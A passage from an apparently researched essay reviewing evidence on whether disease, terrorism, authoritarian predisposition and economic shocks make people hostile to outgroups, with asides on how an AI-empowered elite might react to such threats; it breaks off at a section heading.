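Fincher and Thornhill measured disease in each country by the years of healthy life lost to infections and by how common person-to-person diseases were. Countries with more disease had stronger family ties and were more religious. The same pattern appeared across American states, and it remained after controls for factors such as economic development. Diseases that people catch only from animals were hardly related to either outcome. This fits the theory well, since avoiding other people doesn't protect against animal diseases such as rabies.

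However, family loyalty and religion are not the same as hostility to outsiders. People who are often ill, for example, need relatives to look after them, whatever they think of strangers. Fincher and Thornhill treat favouritism towards one's own group and dislike of others as parts of a single response, but Brewer found that the two often occur separately.

A second problem is that countries are not independent cases. Norway and Sweden have similar levels of disease and similar customs partly because they share a history, so counting them as two confirmations exaggerates the evidence. In Fincher and Thornhill's data, disease and religious participation are positively correlated worldwide, but the correlation is practically zero among the 43 European countries. It is strong across the Americas, Australia and New Zealand, but largely because four rich English-speaking countries differ from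 the rest.

Institutions may also explain both disease and parochialism. An effective state can build sewers and hospitals, which reduce disease, and provide courts and pensions, which make people less dependent on their relatives. Fan, Tybur and Van Lange (2024), in *Salience of infectious diseases did not increase xenophobia during the COVID-19 pandemic*, cite Hruschka and Henrich's point that Western European institutions appeared earlier in places with less disease. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup's finding that people favour their own group more where governments are less effective also fits this explanation. Fan and colleagues add that we cannot tell from national averages whether the individuals who feel most vulnerable to infection are also the most xenophobic.

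### Avoiding the sick or avoiding outsiders

*Disease Salience Effects on Desire for Affiliation With In-Group and Out-Group Members* reports a 2020 experiment with about 270 participants. A reminder of disease made them more eager to avoid Black Americans than white Americans, who were the ingroup. A reminder of a different threat produced no such gap. The effect was small and only just statistically significant.

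*The behavioral immune system is designed to avoid infected individuals, not outgroups* (Van Leeuwen and Petersen, 2018) reports a much larger study, of 1,615 adults in the United States and 1,969 in India, that separated infection from group membership. Participants saw a picture of someone from their own ethnic group or another one, with or without a sign of infection, and rated how comfortable they would be with physical contact. The results indicated that the behavioural immune system makes people avoid anyone who looks infected, whichever group the person belongs to. If it treated outsiders as a source of infection, people should have been wary of them even when they looked healthy. The Indian sample makes the finding more convincing, because all the earlier evidence for a special aversion to outsiders came from Western, industrialised societies.

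Petersen had already used people's memory errors to study how they classify outsiders. In these experiments, participants see several people, each with a statement, and later try to remember who said what. They tend to mix up people they placed in the same mental category. In *Healthy Out-Group Members Are Represented Psychologically as Infected In-Group Members* (Petersen, 2017), participants in two large American samples put healthy outsiders in the same category as visibly infected members of their own group.

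Petersen concluded that people treat any unfamiliar appearance as a possible sign of illness, and have no special category for outsiders as carriers of disease. Outsiders often look unfamiliar, so this reaction can look like support for parasite-stress theory. What looks unfamiliar depends on whom a person is used to seeing. *Pathogens and Immigrants* argues that people learn what is familiar from personal contact, the media and political debate, so an evolved aversion to infection would not prevent a society from becoming more tolerant.

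### Do false alarms produce prejudice?

The usual explanation of how disease leads to prejudice applies the false-alarm argument described earlier to infection. On this argument, people react to a birthmark or a missing limb as if it were a sign of infection, although neither is contagious. If so, people who more often see infection where there is none should be more prejudiced against those who look unusual.

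Van Leeuwen, Jaeger and colleagues (2025), in *The smoke-detector principle of pathogen avoidance*, tested this with 1,450 Americans. They used photographs of 14 volunteers from an earlier Swedish experiment by some of the same researchers. In that experiment, the researchers injected each volunteer once with a bacterial toxin that causes a few hours of inflammation and once with harmless salt water. Each participant in the 2025 study saw seven sick and seven healthy faces, and said whether each person had a contagious disease.

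From the answers, van Leeuwen and colleagues calculated how readily each participant called people sick. If *H* is the proportion of sick faces that a participant called sick, and *F* the proportion of healthy faces that they called sick, the score is

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2,

where *z* converts a proportion into its position on a normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes zero. A participant who says "sick" for five of the sick faces and four of the healthy ones scores about −0.37. A more cautious one who says it for three sick faces and one healthy one scores about 0.62. Lower scores therefore mean a greater readiness to see infection.

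The researchers compared these scores with prejudice towards four groups: the elderly, the obese, people with a missing limb and people with a facial birthmark. Participants who saw more infection were more prejudiced only towards people with a birthmark. This link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for a similar task, in which participants judged whether men in photographs were criminals. This may be because some participants were simply more inclined to judge faces negatively.

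The average score was 0.3, which means that participants leaned towards calling people healthy. An oversensitive alarm would be expected to make them lean towards calling people sick, although participants had nothing to lose by making a mistake. The study also compared people with one another, so it could not detect a bias that everyone shared equally. However, participants who judged more people to be infected were more prejudiced against gay men and lesbians, and the women among them were also more prejudiced against immigrants. The evidence counts against false alarms as a general explanation of prejudice, but it does not rule out every connection between disease and prejudice.

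Surveys of people's fears lead to a similar conclusion. Psychologists distinguish perceived infectability, the belief that one catches diseases easily, from germ aversion, which is discomfort in situations that might spread infection, such as when someone sneezes without covering their mouth (*The Association of Perceived Vulnerability to Disease with Cognitive Restraint*). *A meta-analysis of perceived infectability, germ aversion, disgust and outgroup perceptions* (Howard, Davis and Serviss, 2026) combined results from 74 sources. Perceived infectability was weakly related to disgust and had no statistically significant relationship with how people saw outgroups. Germ aversion was more strongly related to both. Howard and colleagues also tested whether feeling vulnerable makes people more easily disgusted and thereby more negative about outgroups, and found no significant effect.

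This is awkward for the theory, since people who believe they are vulnerable to infection have the most reason to avoid it. Germ aversion may be correlated with prejudice because some people are uneasy about others in general. *Distrust As a Disease Avoidance Strategy* found in three studies that people who are easily disgusted by signs of infection tend to distrust most people, including, in one study, their neighbours. Such a person might dislike immigrants without seeing them as a special source of disease.

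### The pandemic as a test

The COVID-19 pandemic allowed researchers to test whether the threat of disease makes people reject outsiders on a larger scale than laboratory experiments could. A dangerous new disease had arrived from abroad and dominated the news for months. Fan and colleagues surveyed a panel of Dutch adults four times between May 2020 and June 2022, starting with 1,011 people and ending with 537. On a seven-point scale, average concern about catching diseases was about 5.0 in the first two surveys and had fallen to 3.9 by the last, but attitudes to immigrants did not detectably change. Individuals also did not become more hostile to immigrants when their own concern rose. People who were generally more easily disgusted had slightly more negative attitudes, but this was a stable difference between people rather than a response to the virus.

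The immigrant's characteristics mattered much more. Dutch participants read about an immigrant whose origins and behaviour varied, and rated people like him on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 5.29 if he embraced Dutch norms and 3.92 if he rejected them. It was 4.91 if he wanted to improve his neighbourhood and 4.31 if he wanted to amass possessions. Coming from a wealthy family, which would have made him better able to help others, lowered his rating slightly, from 4.65 to 4.56. Participants therefore seem to have cared more about his values and intentions than about how much he could contribute.

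Fan and colleagues had no survey from before the pandemic, but they cite another Dutch study in which prejudice against immigrants was no higher in May 2020 than in 2017. They also cite a German study that found no increase in the stigmatisation of Chinese and Asian-looking people, and an American one that found that authoritarianism increased as infections rose but xenophobia did not. Some people were harassed, and these averages are compatible with a rise in attacks by a small number of people. The Netherlands is also rich and fairly liberal, so people elsewhere might have reacted differently.

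Avoidance and prejudice also don't always occur together, as in the British surveys described in the previous section. Van Leeuwen and colleagues give the example of someone who runs errands for a sick neighbour while keeping a safe distance. In a small band where people depended on one another, this would often have been better than turning against the neighbour.

A defender of the theory could reply that COVID-19 never fully activated the behavioural immune system, because many carriers looked healthy. *Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19) and Its Psychobehavioral Consequences* makes a similar point to explain why some people ignored safety measures, though it also reports that Croatians preferred to keep more distance from others and were more averse to germs during the pandemic than before it. The reply might work for a theory about visible symptoms, but it is less helpful to Buchanan and Powell,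 who hold that people learn about dangerous outsiders mostly from what they are told. Few people in 2020 could have avoided hearing that a deadly disease had come from abroad.

### The plasticity account without infection

Buchanan and Powell could remove infection from their list of cues and keep the others. The evidence that war hardens attitudes to former enemies does not depend on disease, and neither do the experiments in which descriptions of economic or cultural threats made students more negative about immigrants. The Dutch participants' dislike of immigrants who rejected local norms even fits the idea of a social parasite, but it also fits symbolic threat, which needs no evolutionary explanation.

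Frequent childhood infections could still make people warier of outsiders for life, perhaps by repeatedly activating the immune system. The pandemic surveys and the experiments with reminders of disease do not test this, because they only examine whether adults change their attitudes in response to current danger. The comparisons between countries are compatible with such an effect, but they are equally compatible with a purely cultural explanation in which norms against mixing with outsiders last longer where they do more good.

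Without evidence that the threat of disease makes people reject outsiders, the case for an evolved mechanism is weaker. People can work out that a rival group might take their land, so their hostility to rivals is not good evidence of a special adaptation. An automatic aversion to healthy strangers would have been better evidence because, on this theory, people had it long before anyone knew about germs.

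Buchanan and Powell would also need another explanation for propaganda that compares people to vermin or disease. Van Leeuwen and colleagues mention the possibility that people use such language to signal that a group has no value and to mobilise others against it. If so, its success would depend less on the amount of disease than on whether influential people want to turn others against the group. Freeing an elite from infection would not remove that motive, and on the present evidence it would probably do little to make the elite more inclusive.

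## Who becomes intolerant under threat?

Most of the studies of conflict and disease compare the average attitudes of people who face a threat with those of people who do not, which doesn't show whether everyone changes a little or a few people change a lot. The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Karen Stenner think that threat mainly changes people who already have a strong preference for conformity. If so, two groups facing the same danger could react very differently because one has more members with that preference.

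### A preference for sameness

The authoritarian predisposition is a lasting preference for sameness and obedience within a group over freedom and difference. Stenner and Haidt (2018), in *Authoritarianism Is Not a Momentary Madness*, estimate that about a third of people have it. They describe it as substantially heritable and trace it mostly to low openness to new experience and a limited ability to deal with complexity. They distinguish it from ordinary conservatism, which they define as a dislike of change. Authoritarians dislike difference, and may welcome the overthrow of established institutions if they expect that to bring more unity.

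Earlier research had trouble measuring the predisposition without also measuring the intolerance it was meant to explain. If a questionnaire counts hostility to minorities as a sign of authoritarianism, it is no surprise that authoritarians turn out to be hostile to minorities. Stenner's *Kindred Spirits, Common Spark*, a chapter of her 2005 book, therefore separates the predisposition from the racial, political and moral intolerance it can produce. She usually measures it by asking people what they value in children. Washington Monthly's *Authoritarianism* lists the four choices that the American National Election Study has offered since 1992:

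- independence or respect for elders
- self-reliance or obedience
- curiosity or good manners
- being considerate or being well behaved

The second answer in each pair counts as authoritarian, and the total runs from 0 to 1, so someone who gives two such answers scores 0.5. None of the questions mentions minorities, crime or politics.

People's answers are fairly stable. In *What Are You Afraid of?* (2022), Stevens and Banducci report that when a British panel answered similar questions three times in about a year, scores from any two rounds correlated at about 0.75. The predisposition may still change over longer periods. In *The Economic Origins of Authoritarian Values* (2021), Ballard-Rosa, Malik and colleagues argue that long-run economic change partly shapes it.

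### How threat could activate it

Feldman and Stenner's theory emphasizes normative threat, which is anything that makes a group seem to lack shared values or leaders who deserve respect. Stenner reasons that large, diverse societies have no common ancestry to unite them, so they depend on common authority and values. People who care strongly about unity will therefore find a discredited leader or a bitter public disagreement alarming, even when nobody is in physical danger.

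One can write the theory as an equation:

intolerance = *a* + *b*(predisposition) + *c*(threat) + *d*(predisposition × threat)

Here *a* is the intolerance of the least authoritarian person in calm conditions, and *b* is how much more intolerant the most authoritarian person is in the same conditions. *c* is the effect of threat on the least authoritarian person, and *d* is how much this effect grows as the predisposition gets stronger. The effect of threat on any individual is therefore *c* + *d* × predisposition.

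Suppose intolerance runs from 0 to 100, predisposition and threat run from 0 to 1, and *a* is 20, *b* is 10, *c* is 0 and *d* is 40. With no threat, the least authoritarian person scores 20 and the most authoritarian scores 30, a difference an observer would hardly notice. Under full threat, the first still scores 20 but the second scores 20 + 10 + 40 = 70, so the gap widens from 10 points to 50.

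Now suppose that *c* is −20, because people who like diversity defend it more firmly when others attack it. Threat then makes the least authoritarian person 20 points more tolerant and the most authoritarian person 20 points less tolerant. If the average predisposition is 0.5, average intolerance does not change, so the effect would be invisible in a poll that gave only the average. Something like this could have happened during the pandemic. Fan and colleagues found no detectable change in Dutch attitudes to immigrants, but Ellwood (2021), in *Study suggests existential threat stemming from COVID-19 has intensified the link*, reported research in which the threat of the virus strengthened anti-immigrant and nationalist views among authoritarians.

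Feldman and Stenner (1997), in *Perceived Threat and Authoritarianism*, tested the theory with data on individuals. Much of the earlier research had compared whole societies or periods, so it could not show which people had changed. They found no evidence that a sense of threat to society had a direct effect, but significant evidence that it strengthened the effect of the predisposition (*d* in the equation was positive).

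A survey cannot rule out that intolerant people simply notice more threats, so Stenner also ran experiments in which she randomly assigned people to conditions, some of which raised normative threat. In *Manipulating Threat and Reassurance*, she lists her main sources as a 1995 experiment, a 1997 survey in Durham and a larger 1999 study, all of which she helped design. According to Stenner and Haidt's summary, normative threat greatly increased the effect of the predisposition on racial, political and moral intolerance in every case.

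This intolerance also seems to spread from one target to others. Stenner and Haidt write that if fear of Muslim immigration activates the predisposition, authoritarians will usually also demand limits on free speech, fewer rights for gay people and harsher treatment of criminals. They cite a finding that the strongest predictors of a vote for Brexit included support for the death penalty and for the public whipping of sex offenders, neither of which concerns the European Union. This qualifies the idea that people withdraw concern only from the group they fear. Barceló found that war hardly affected attitudes towards groups with no part in it, but an average across everyone exposed to war could hide a broader reaction among authoritarians.

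### When tolerant people change more

Research on terrorism produced nearly the opposite result. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans supported restrictions on civil liberties that they would normally have opposed. Hetherington and Suhay (2011), in *Authoritarianism, Threat, and Americans' Support for the War on Terror*, found in two national surveys that people high in authoritarianism favoured aggressive and restrictive policies whether or not they felt threatened, whereas less authoritarian people moved towards these policies when they perceived a threat from terrorism. On Feldman and Stenner's theory, the support should instead have come from authoritarians whose predisposition the attacks had activated.

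The equation can describe this result too, with a positive *c* and a negative *d*. The table compares the earlier example with one in which *a* is 20, *b* is 40, *c* is 30 and *d* is −30:

| Invented example | Least authoritarian, calm | Least authoritarian, threatened | Most authoritarian, calm | Most authoritarian, threatened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman and Stenner's pattern | 20 | 20 | 30 | 70 |
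| Hetherington and Suhay's pattern | 20 | 50 | 60 | 60 |

In the second row, threat makes people more alike, because the tolerant become more like those who were intolerant already.

Other attacks give this pattern mixed support. Varol, Velioğlu and Yılmaz (2025), in *The Effect of Different Threat Types on Political Attitudes and Prosocial Behavior*, cite a study in which prejudice against Muslims and immigrants rose after the 2005 London bombings, especially among liberals. Other studies they cite found no significant change in attitudes to immigration after the Charlie Hebdo attack in Paris, and more favourable attitudes towards outgroups after the 2011 attacks in Norway. The Norwegian killer was a far-right extremist who hated immigrants, so if people turn against whoever they hold responsible, we would expect sympathy for immigrants to rise.

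### A bombing during an election

Stevens and Banducci think both patterns can occur at once because physical danger changes people low in authoritarianism, while normative threat changes people high in it. They tested this with the British Election Study, which was interviewing about 1,000 people a day when a suicide bomber killed 22 people in Manchester on 22 May 2017.

Stevens and Banducci counted people as perceiving a terrorist threat if they named terrorism or a related problem as the country's most important issue. The share who did so rose from 12 to 33 per cent after the bombing, and the increase was largest among authoritarians. They measured normative threat by the average distance between where a person placed themselves on a left-right scale and where they placed the two main parties and their leaders. The idea is that people who feel far from everyone likely to govern will have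 little confidence in authority.

All the outcomes ran from 0 to 1, with 1 the most conservative answer. The estimates for two of them, at low and high levels of each threat, were:

| Group and kind of threat | Preferring immigration control to EU market access | Feeling British rather than European |
|---|---|---|
| Least authoritarian, terrorist threat | 0.22 to 0.40 | 0.50 to 0.60 |
| Most authoritarian, terrorist threat | 0.53 to 0.63 | 0.67 to 0.68 |
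| Least authoritarian, normative threat | 0.30 to 0.27 | 0.56 to 0.51 |
| Most authoritarian, normative threat | 0.53 to 0.60 | 0.61 to 0.74 |

Terrorist threat changed the least authoritarian people more than the most authoritarian, while normative threat widened the differences between the two groups. Across seven outcomes, 11 of the 14 tests of whether a threat's effect depended on authoritarian predisposition were statistically significant.

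Problems with the measures make these results less decisive. Stevens and Banducci counted some answers about immigration, such as "we need to close the borders", as concern about terrorism, which may partly explain why terrorist threat had its largest effect on views about immigration. The measure of normative threat also partly picks out people with extreme views. If people place one party at 2 and the other at 8, someone at 5 is on average 3 points away from the parties, while someone at 0 or 10 is on average 5 points away. People with extreme views are likely to be left-wing among the least authoritarian and right-wing among the most authoritarian, which alone could make the groups seem to move apart. However, the researchers found the same pattern with other measures, including dissatisfaction with British democracy.

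The bombing's overall effect was small. Stevens and Banducci estimate that, through both kinds of threat together, it moved the most authoritarian people 5.9 points out of 100 towards immigration control and the least authoritarian 3.7 points. On most other questions the least authoritarian moved further, but by only a couple of points.

How leaders respond may determine which pattern dominates. After the 2001 attacks, Republicans and Democrats sang "God Bless America" together on the steps of the Capitol, and trust in government rose sharply. Stevens and Banducci suggest that this unity reassured authoritarians even though it did not reduce the physical danger, which still frightened everyone else. In Britain, elites were divided after the 2017 attacks. The opposition leader Jeremy Corbyn linked the attacks to foreign policy and cuts in police funding, and newspapers criticized him over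 past contacts with the IRA.

### Other threats and other countries

Terrorism is an unusual threat, and most of this research comes from a few rich countries. *The Association Between Threat and Politics Depends on the Type of Threat* (Brandt, Turner-Zwinkels and colleagues, 2020) used surveys of 60,378 people in 56 countries to compare six threats with five measures of political belief. The threats were violence such as war or terrorism, neighbourhood crime, police interference and racism, economic insecurity, poverty, and government surveillance. Of the 30 associations, six linked threat to more right-wing beliefs, nine linked it to more left-wing ones, and 15 were too weak to distinguish from zero.

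People can give left-wing answers on some questions and less inclusive answers on others. Those who had gone without food or medicine wanted incomes to be more equal, but they were also more likely to say that men and citizens should get priority when jobs are scarce. Fear of violence was linked to the same preference, but worry about losing one's job was not. This last result is hard to reconcile with the idea that every threat narrows concern for outsiders, although people worried about unemployment might still resent immigrants for other reasons.

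The same threat was also associated with different politics in different countries. On a left-right scale from 0 to 1, the Americans most worried about violence placed themselves 0.13 further right than the least worried. In Kazakhstan, the most worried placed themselves 0.10 further left. Brandt and colleagues examined 26 country characteristics, including inequality and the quality of government, but few helped explain such differences. These results also don't show that threat changed people's politics, because each person answered the survey only once.

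More recent studies suggest a more general link between threat and support for strong rulers. *Authoritarianism and Threat in 59 Nations* (2026) covers 84,677 people and finds that those who perceive greater realistic threat are more likely to support autocracy, whether they are on the left or the right. The association was stronger on the right and in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. Researchers had previously studied this link almost entirely among Western conservatives, according to PsyPost's *Fear predicts authoritarian attitudes across cultures with conservatives most affected*. *Realistic threats escalating societal conflict*, on South Korea's political crisis of 2024 and 2025, found that realistic threat predicted support for a strong leader but symbolic threat did not. The result for symbolic threat is some evidence against a theory that emphasises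 values and consensus, although symbolic threat from an outgroup is not quite the same as disunity within one's own group.

Inclusion itself may be a normative threat to authoritarians. *Social Equality Is Rather Threatening Than Normative to Authoritarians* (Hadarics, 2025) found that authoritarianism predicts prejudice more strongly in more equal and inclusive countries, and concluded that equality activates the predisposition. A less alarming explanation is that almost everyone expresses some prejudice in countries where it is normal, so personality makes less difference there. *Authoritarianism and Intolerance Under Autocratic and Democratic Regimes* (Dunn, 2014) used data on 75,478 people in 75 countries to test Stenner's worry that open disagreement in democracies provokes a dangerous intolerance. It also found a stronger link between authoritarianism and intolerance in democracies,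 but authoritarians there were still more tolerant than those in autocracies. Living in an inclusive society seems to make even authoritarians more tolerant, though it changes them less than it changes their neighbours.

### The members of a ruling group

None of this refutes Buchanan and Powell, since members of a species can share a capacity and still differ in how readily they use it. Early surroundings might determine how strong someone's predisposition is, and later events might determine whether it affects their behaviour. That would combine developmental plasticity with a momentary response, though nobody has shown that the predisposition develops this way.

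Normative threat is harder to fit into their theory. The dangers on their list come from outsiders, but a group can lose its unity without them. An AI-empowered elite with nothing to fear from the population might still quarrel over who should lead it or what its AI should do. If Stenner is right, such a quarrel could make the elite's authoritarian members less tolerant of everyone who differs from them, including people who had no part in it.

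Individual differences also make a small group less predictable than a large population. If a third of people are authoritarian, a randomly chosen ruling group of nine would have three authoritarians on average, but it would have an authoritarian majority about 14 per cent of the time and no authoritarians about 3 per cent of the time. An authoritarian majority would be practically impossible in a randomly chosen assembly of a thousand. If one member of the elite could make all the decisions, that person's reaction would matter more than any average.

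There is little research on how these traits are distributed among elites, who are not a random sample of the population. In PsyPost's *New study untangles the links between terrorism threat*, Stevens mentions an article with Bishin and Barr on authoritarianism among Latin American elites. But no study appears to have tested whether threat activates the predisposition in people who hold great political or economic power. Stenner and Haidt say that their theory describes followers, and that a leader can use authoritarian rhetoric successfully without being authoritarian. Such a leader has to care about what followers want. An elite whose AI provided its security would need fewer followers, so its own members' traits would matter more.

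An elite of engineers and entrepreneurs might be open to new experience and therefore low in authoritarianism. This would give limited protection against intolerance, because Hetherington and Suhay found that people low in authoritarianism are the ones who become less tolerant when they fear for their safety. It would not make the elite generous either. Stenner and Haidt report that people who favour free markets and oppose redistribution tend to be no more authoritarian than others, and sometimes less, so such an elite could accept every religion and way of life while refusing to pay for other people's food.

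## Economic crises, import competition and hostility to outgroups

Dislike of outsiders can make people feel threatened, so economists have studied real losses that people could not have caused. If hardship narrows moral concern, hostility to outsiders should grow most where an economic shock destroys the most jobs.

### How to measure an import shock

China's share of the world's manufactured exports rose from 4.8 per cent in 2000 to 15.1 per cent in 2010, and many factories in rich countries closed because they could not compete. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, used this surge to study American politics. Their method has three steps:

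1. Divide the country into areas within which people commute to work, and record the share of each area's workers in each industry before the surge.
2. Measure how much Chinese imports grew nationally in each industry, relative to the size of the American market for its products.
3. For each area, multiply each industry's share of local jobs by that industry's import growth, and add up the results.

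Suppose that the Chinese import share of the market grows by 10 percentage points in furniture and 1 point in aircraft parts. A town with 20 per cent of its workers in furniture and 10 per cent in aircraft parts has an exposure of 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.1 points. A town with those percentages reversed has an exposure of 1.2 points, even though just as many people work in factories. The method compares places like these.

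But Americans might import more furniture simply because they are buying more furniture, in which case local furniture makers could be doing well. Autor and colleagues therefore used an instrument, a variable that predicts American imports but does not depend on American demand. Their instrument was the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. If Chinese furniture sells better in all of them at once, Chinese factories have probably become more competitive. The researchers used only the part of American import growth that this instrument predicted.

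The method still assumes that furniture towns would not have changed their politics for reasons unrelated to trade. Researchers can make this assumption more plausible by comparing similar places, but they cannot prove it.

### Votes in the United States and Western Europe

Autor and colleagues compared congressional districts at the 75th and 25th percentiles of exposure to import competition. Between 2002 and 2010, the chance of electing a Republican rose by 11.8 percentage points more in the more exposed district. The Republican share of the vote did not detectably rise, so the party seems to have gained votes mainly where the contest was close. In presidential elections, the more exposed counties moved towards the Republican by about one percentage point, a borderline statistically significant shift. The congressional result is also somewhat fragile, because the estimate is precise only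 when the researchers compare districts within the same part of the country. They call their evidence "strong though not definitive".

In counties where most adults were non-Hispanic whites, exposure to import competition helped conservative Republicans. In other counties it helped liberal Democrats, whose probability of winning rose by 21.5 percentage points more in exposed places between 2002 and 2016. There were few such counties, so this estimate is less certain, but the result is hard to explain if hardship simply makes everyone less inclusive. Autor and colleagues suggest that groups may have been competing for public money, because import competition led more people to claim government benefits and reduced local tax revenue. Each group would then support the politicians it regarded as its own, as realistic conflict theory predicts.

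A vote for a Republican is a poor measure of hostility to outsiders, since the voter may only want lower taxes. In *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, Colantone and Stanig (2017) applied a similar method to 76 elections in 15 Western European countries between 1988 and 2007, but used a better measure, scoring each party's nationalism from its manifesto. A party's score rose with statements that praised the national way of life, traditional morality or law and order, or that rejected multiculturalism, and fell with statements of the opposite kind.

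Regions with more exposure to Chinese imports voted for parties that were more nationalist. In a region at the 75th percentile of exposure, Chinese imports per worker grew by about €50 more over two years than in one at the 25th, and radical-right parties won about 0.7 percentage points more of the vote. These parties averaged 5 per cent of the vote, so the effect is modest but not trivial. It remained in an analysis that allowed political trends to differ with regions' shares of foreign-born residents.

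Service workers and public employees reacted about as strongly as everyone else in their region, although their jobs were not exposed to Chinese competition. Colantone and Stanig infer that people respond to the decline of their community as well as to their own losses. For the plasticity account, this means that someone can react to a danger that mostly affects their neighbours.

But Colantone and Stanig do not think these voters necessarily wanted to exclude anyone. In their view, people who lose from trade might at first prefer compensation, such as a generous welfare state. When they stop believing that governments will provide it, they turn to parties that promise to keep foreign goods out. Many of those parties also promise to keep foreigners out, so election results alone cannot show which promise attracted voters.

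### Authoritarian values in Britain

In July 2017, Ballard-Rosa and colleagues surveyed 1,913 British adults about their values and matched each person's postcode to the growth of Chinese imports in the local labour market between 1991 and 2007. Where import growth was two standard deviations higher, authoritarian values were about a third of a standard deviation higher. They estimate that this difference was enough to raise support for Brexit by about four percentage points. But values varied much more between individuals than between places, and import growth alone accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation.

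The questionnaire covered three sides of authoritarianism: aggression, submission to leaders and attachment to convention. Only aggression was clearly related to the shock. People in the hardest-hit areas were more likely to agree that "strong punishments are necessary to send a message", but were not detectably more willing to trust their leaders. Ballard-Rosa and colleagues attribute the aggression to frustration, which they think comes more from people losing the ability to provide for a family and the standing they expected to have than from poverty itself. They conclude that jobs and training may help more than payments. If they are right, giving an economically superfluous population an income would not by itself prevent this anger.

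The survey took place only once, so the areas might have differed before the imports arrived. Ballard-Rosa and colleagues checked this with surveys from 1993 and 1994, and found no statistically significant difference between areas that later had large shocks and those that had small ones. The check is only partly reassuring, because it covered just 64 areas and people in the areas that were later hit hardest already gave slightly more authoritarian answers to five of the six questions. The questions about aggression concern criminals and people who defy authority, so they measure punitiveness more directly than hostility to other groups.

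### Robots and AI

Chinese imports might provoke nationalism because they come from foreigners, which is not true of job losses caused by machines. In 2021 Massimo Anelli, with Colantone and Stanig, published a study of industrial robots and voting in 13 Western European countries. They used each person's age, sex, education and region to estimate what job that person would probably have held before robots spread, and how easily a robot could do it. They combined this with the speed at which robots spread in the person's country. They did not rely on people's current jobs because robots might already have changed them. For example, a man who lost his place on an assembly line to a robot might by then be driving a taxi.

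People who were more vulnerable to robots by this measure were more likely to vote for the radical right. They also felt worse off, less satisfied with democracy and less able to influence politics. Hostility to foreigners can therefore gain support even when foreigners did not cause the loss. This is hard to explain if people react only to the group that endangers them, but it fits the view that someone has to tell them who is to blame.

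These results may not extend to AI, because imports and robots mostly displaced factory workers, whereas AI can also do the work of accountants, translators and programmers. In the British survey, graduates were noticeably less authoritarian than people with few qualifications, so they might react differently to losing their jobs. But they may also have expected more from their careers, which would make the disappointment worse if the frustration account is right.

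### Why financial crises differ from other recessions

*Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) covers 827 elections in 20 rich democracies between 1870 and 2014, though its classification of extremist parties starts in 1919. In the five years after a systemic banking crisis, the far right's share of the vote rose by about 30 per cent on average, which would take a party from 10 per cent of the vote to about 13 per cent. The far left did not gain as much.

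Ordinary recessions had little or no such effect, and the most severe economic collapses without a financial crash did not produce a similar reaction either. If scarcity itself were the cue for turning against outsiders, equally deep slumps should have had similar effects.

*The political aftermath of financial crises* (2015), a summary by Funke and colleagues of their research, suggests several reasons for the difference. People may excuse a slump that follows a war or a rise in oil prices, but see a banking crisis as the result of greed, favouritism and bad policy. Bank bailouts are unpopular, and disputes between creditors and debtors may be especially bitter. These explanations all involve blame, but they do not explain why voters turned to parties that often blamed minorities or foreigners, when the obvious culprits were bankers and politicians.

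Most of the effects faded within ten years. That would suggest a temporary response to circumstances rather than a lasting change in character, although parties can also lose votes for other reasons. *The Financial Crisis Is Still Empowering Far-Right Populists*, a later article by the same researchers on History News Network, was less reassuring about the 2008 crash.

### Cold summers and falling cotton prices

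In *Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks*, Anderson, Johnson and Koyama studied a much more serious form of hostility than votes, using records of 1,366 persecutions of Jews in 936 European cities between 1100 and 1800. Cold growing seasons reduced harvests, and nobody could influence the temperature, so the weather is a better natural experiment than most. When the previous five years were one standard deviation colder, the probability of a persecution rose from about 2 per cent to between 3 and 3.5 per cent.

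The effect was strongest where the soil was poor, as one would expect if hunger was the cause. It was also strongest in weak states, and the paper attributes part of the long decline in persecutions to stronger states and more integrated markets. A VoxEU column on an earlier version of the research reported that weather had no discernible effect on expulsions after 1600.

Besides hunger, persecutors may have been motivated by the chance to take their victims' property or escape their debts. In *Economic Shocks, Inter-Ethnic Complementarities and the Persecution of Minorities*, Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2017) use the massacres during the Black Death to argue that the incentive to persecute also depended on whether the minority's work complemented the majority's or competed with it.

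A similar claim about the American South has held up less well. In 1940 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Robert Sears reported that lynchings between 1882 and 1930 were more common in years when cotton was worth less. They thought white farmers were taking out their frustration on Black people, who had not caused the fall in prices. The study became a standard example of scapegoating in psychology textbooks.

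Lynching declined over these decades while the economy grew, and any two series with opposite trends will be correlated, even if neither affects the other. Joseph Hepworth and Stephen West reanalysed the data in 1988 with methods that allow for such trends, and found a weaker relationship. In 1998, Donald Green, Jack Glaser and Andrew Rich extended the series into the Great Depression, when cotton prices collapsed but lynchings did not surge, and the relationship largely disappeared. They also found no link between unemployment and hate crimes in New York City in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

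The European evidence is stronger because it covers hundreds of cities with different weather, whereas Hovland and Sears in effect studied one region over 49 years. But the failure of the American correlation in the 1930s is still informative, because frustration must have been widespread then. If frustration automatically led to violence against the nearest vulnerable group, the Depression should have been the clearest case.

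### Choosing whom to blame

The political results of the Depression differed greatly between countries. The Nazis blamed Jews, among others, for Germany's misery. In the United States, Franklin Roosevelt blamed "economic royalists", meaning the very rich, and his New Deal created public jobs, unemployment insurance and old-age pensions. Hardship there helped to widen the obligations that citizens recognised towards one another.

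The New Deal was less inclusive than this suggests. The Social Security Act of 1935 left out farm and domestic workers, and therefore most Black workers in the South. During the same decade, local officials pressed large numbers of Mexicans and Mexican Americans to leave the country. Solidarity grew much more between classes than between races. Roosevelt had also named an outgroup, though a rich and powerful one.

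Leaders are limited to accusations that voters find believable. Autor and colleagues describe models in which an economic shock can lead people to identify mainly with their class, and demand redistribution, or mainly with their nation or ethnic group. Politicians can then gain by encouraging national or ethnic identity. Autor and colleagues suspect that the shift in identity and politicians' encouragement of it reinforce each other.

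The timing of the American results is consistent with this. Chinese imports had been growing rapidly since 2001, but exposed districts were no more likely to elect Republicans in 2004, 2006 or 2008. They became more likely to do so in 2010, when the Tea Party, a conservative movement within the Republican Party, was offering voters a new kind of candidate. Nearly a decade of job losses had not been enough to produce that change, but the financial crisis had also happened by then, so the timing does not prove that the candidates made the difference.

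### The people who gained

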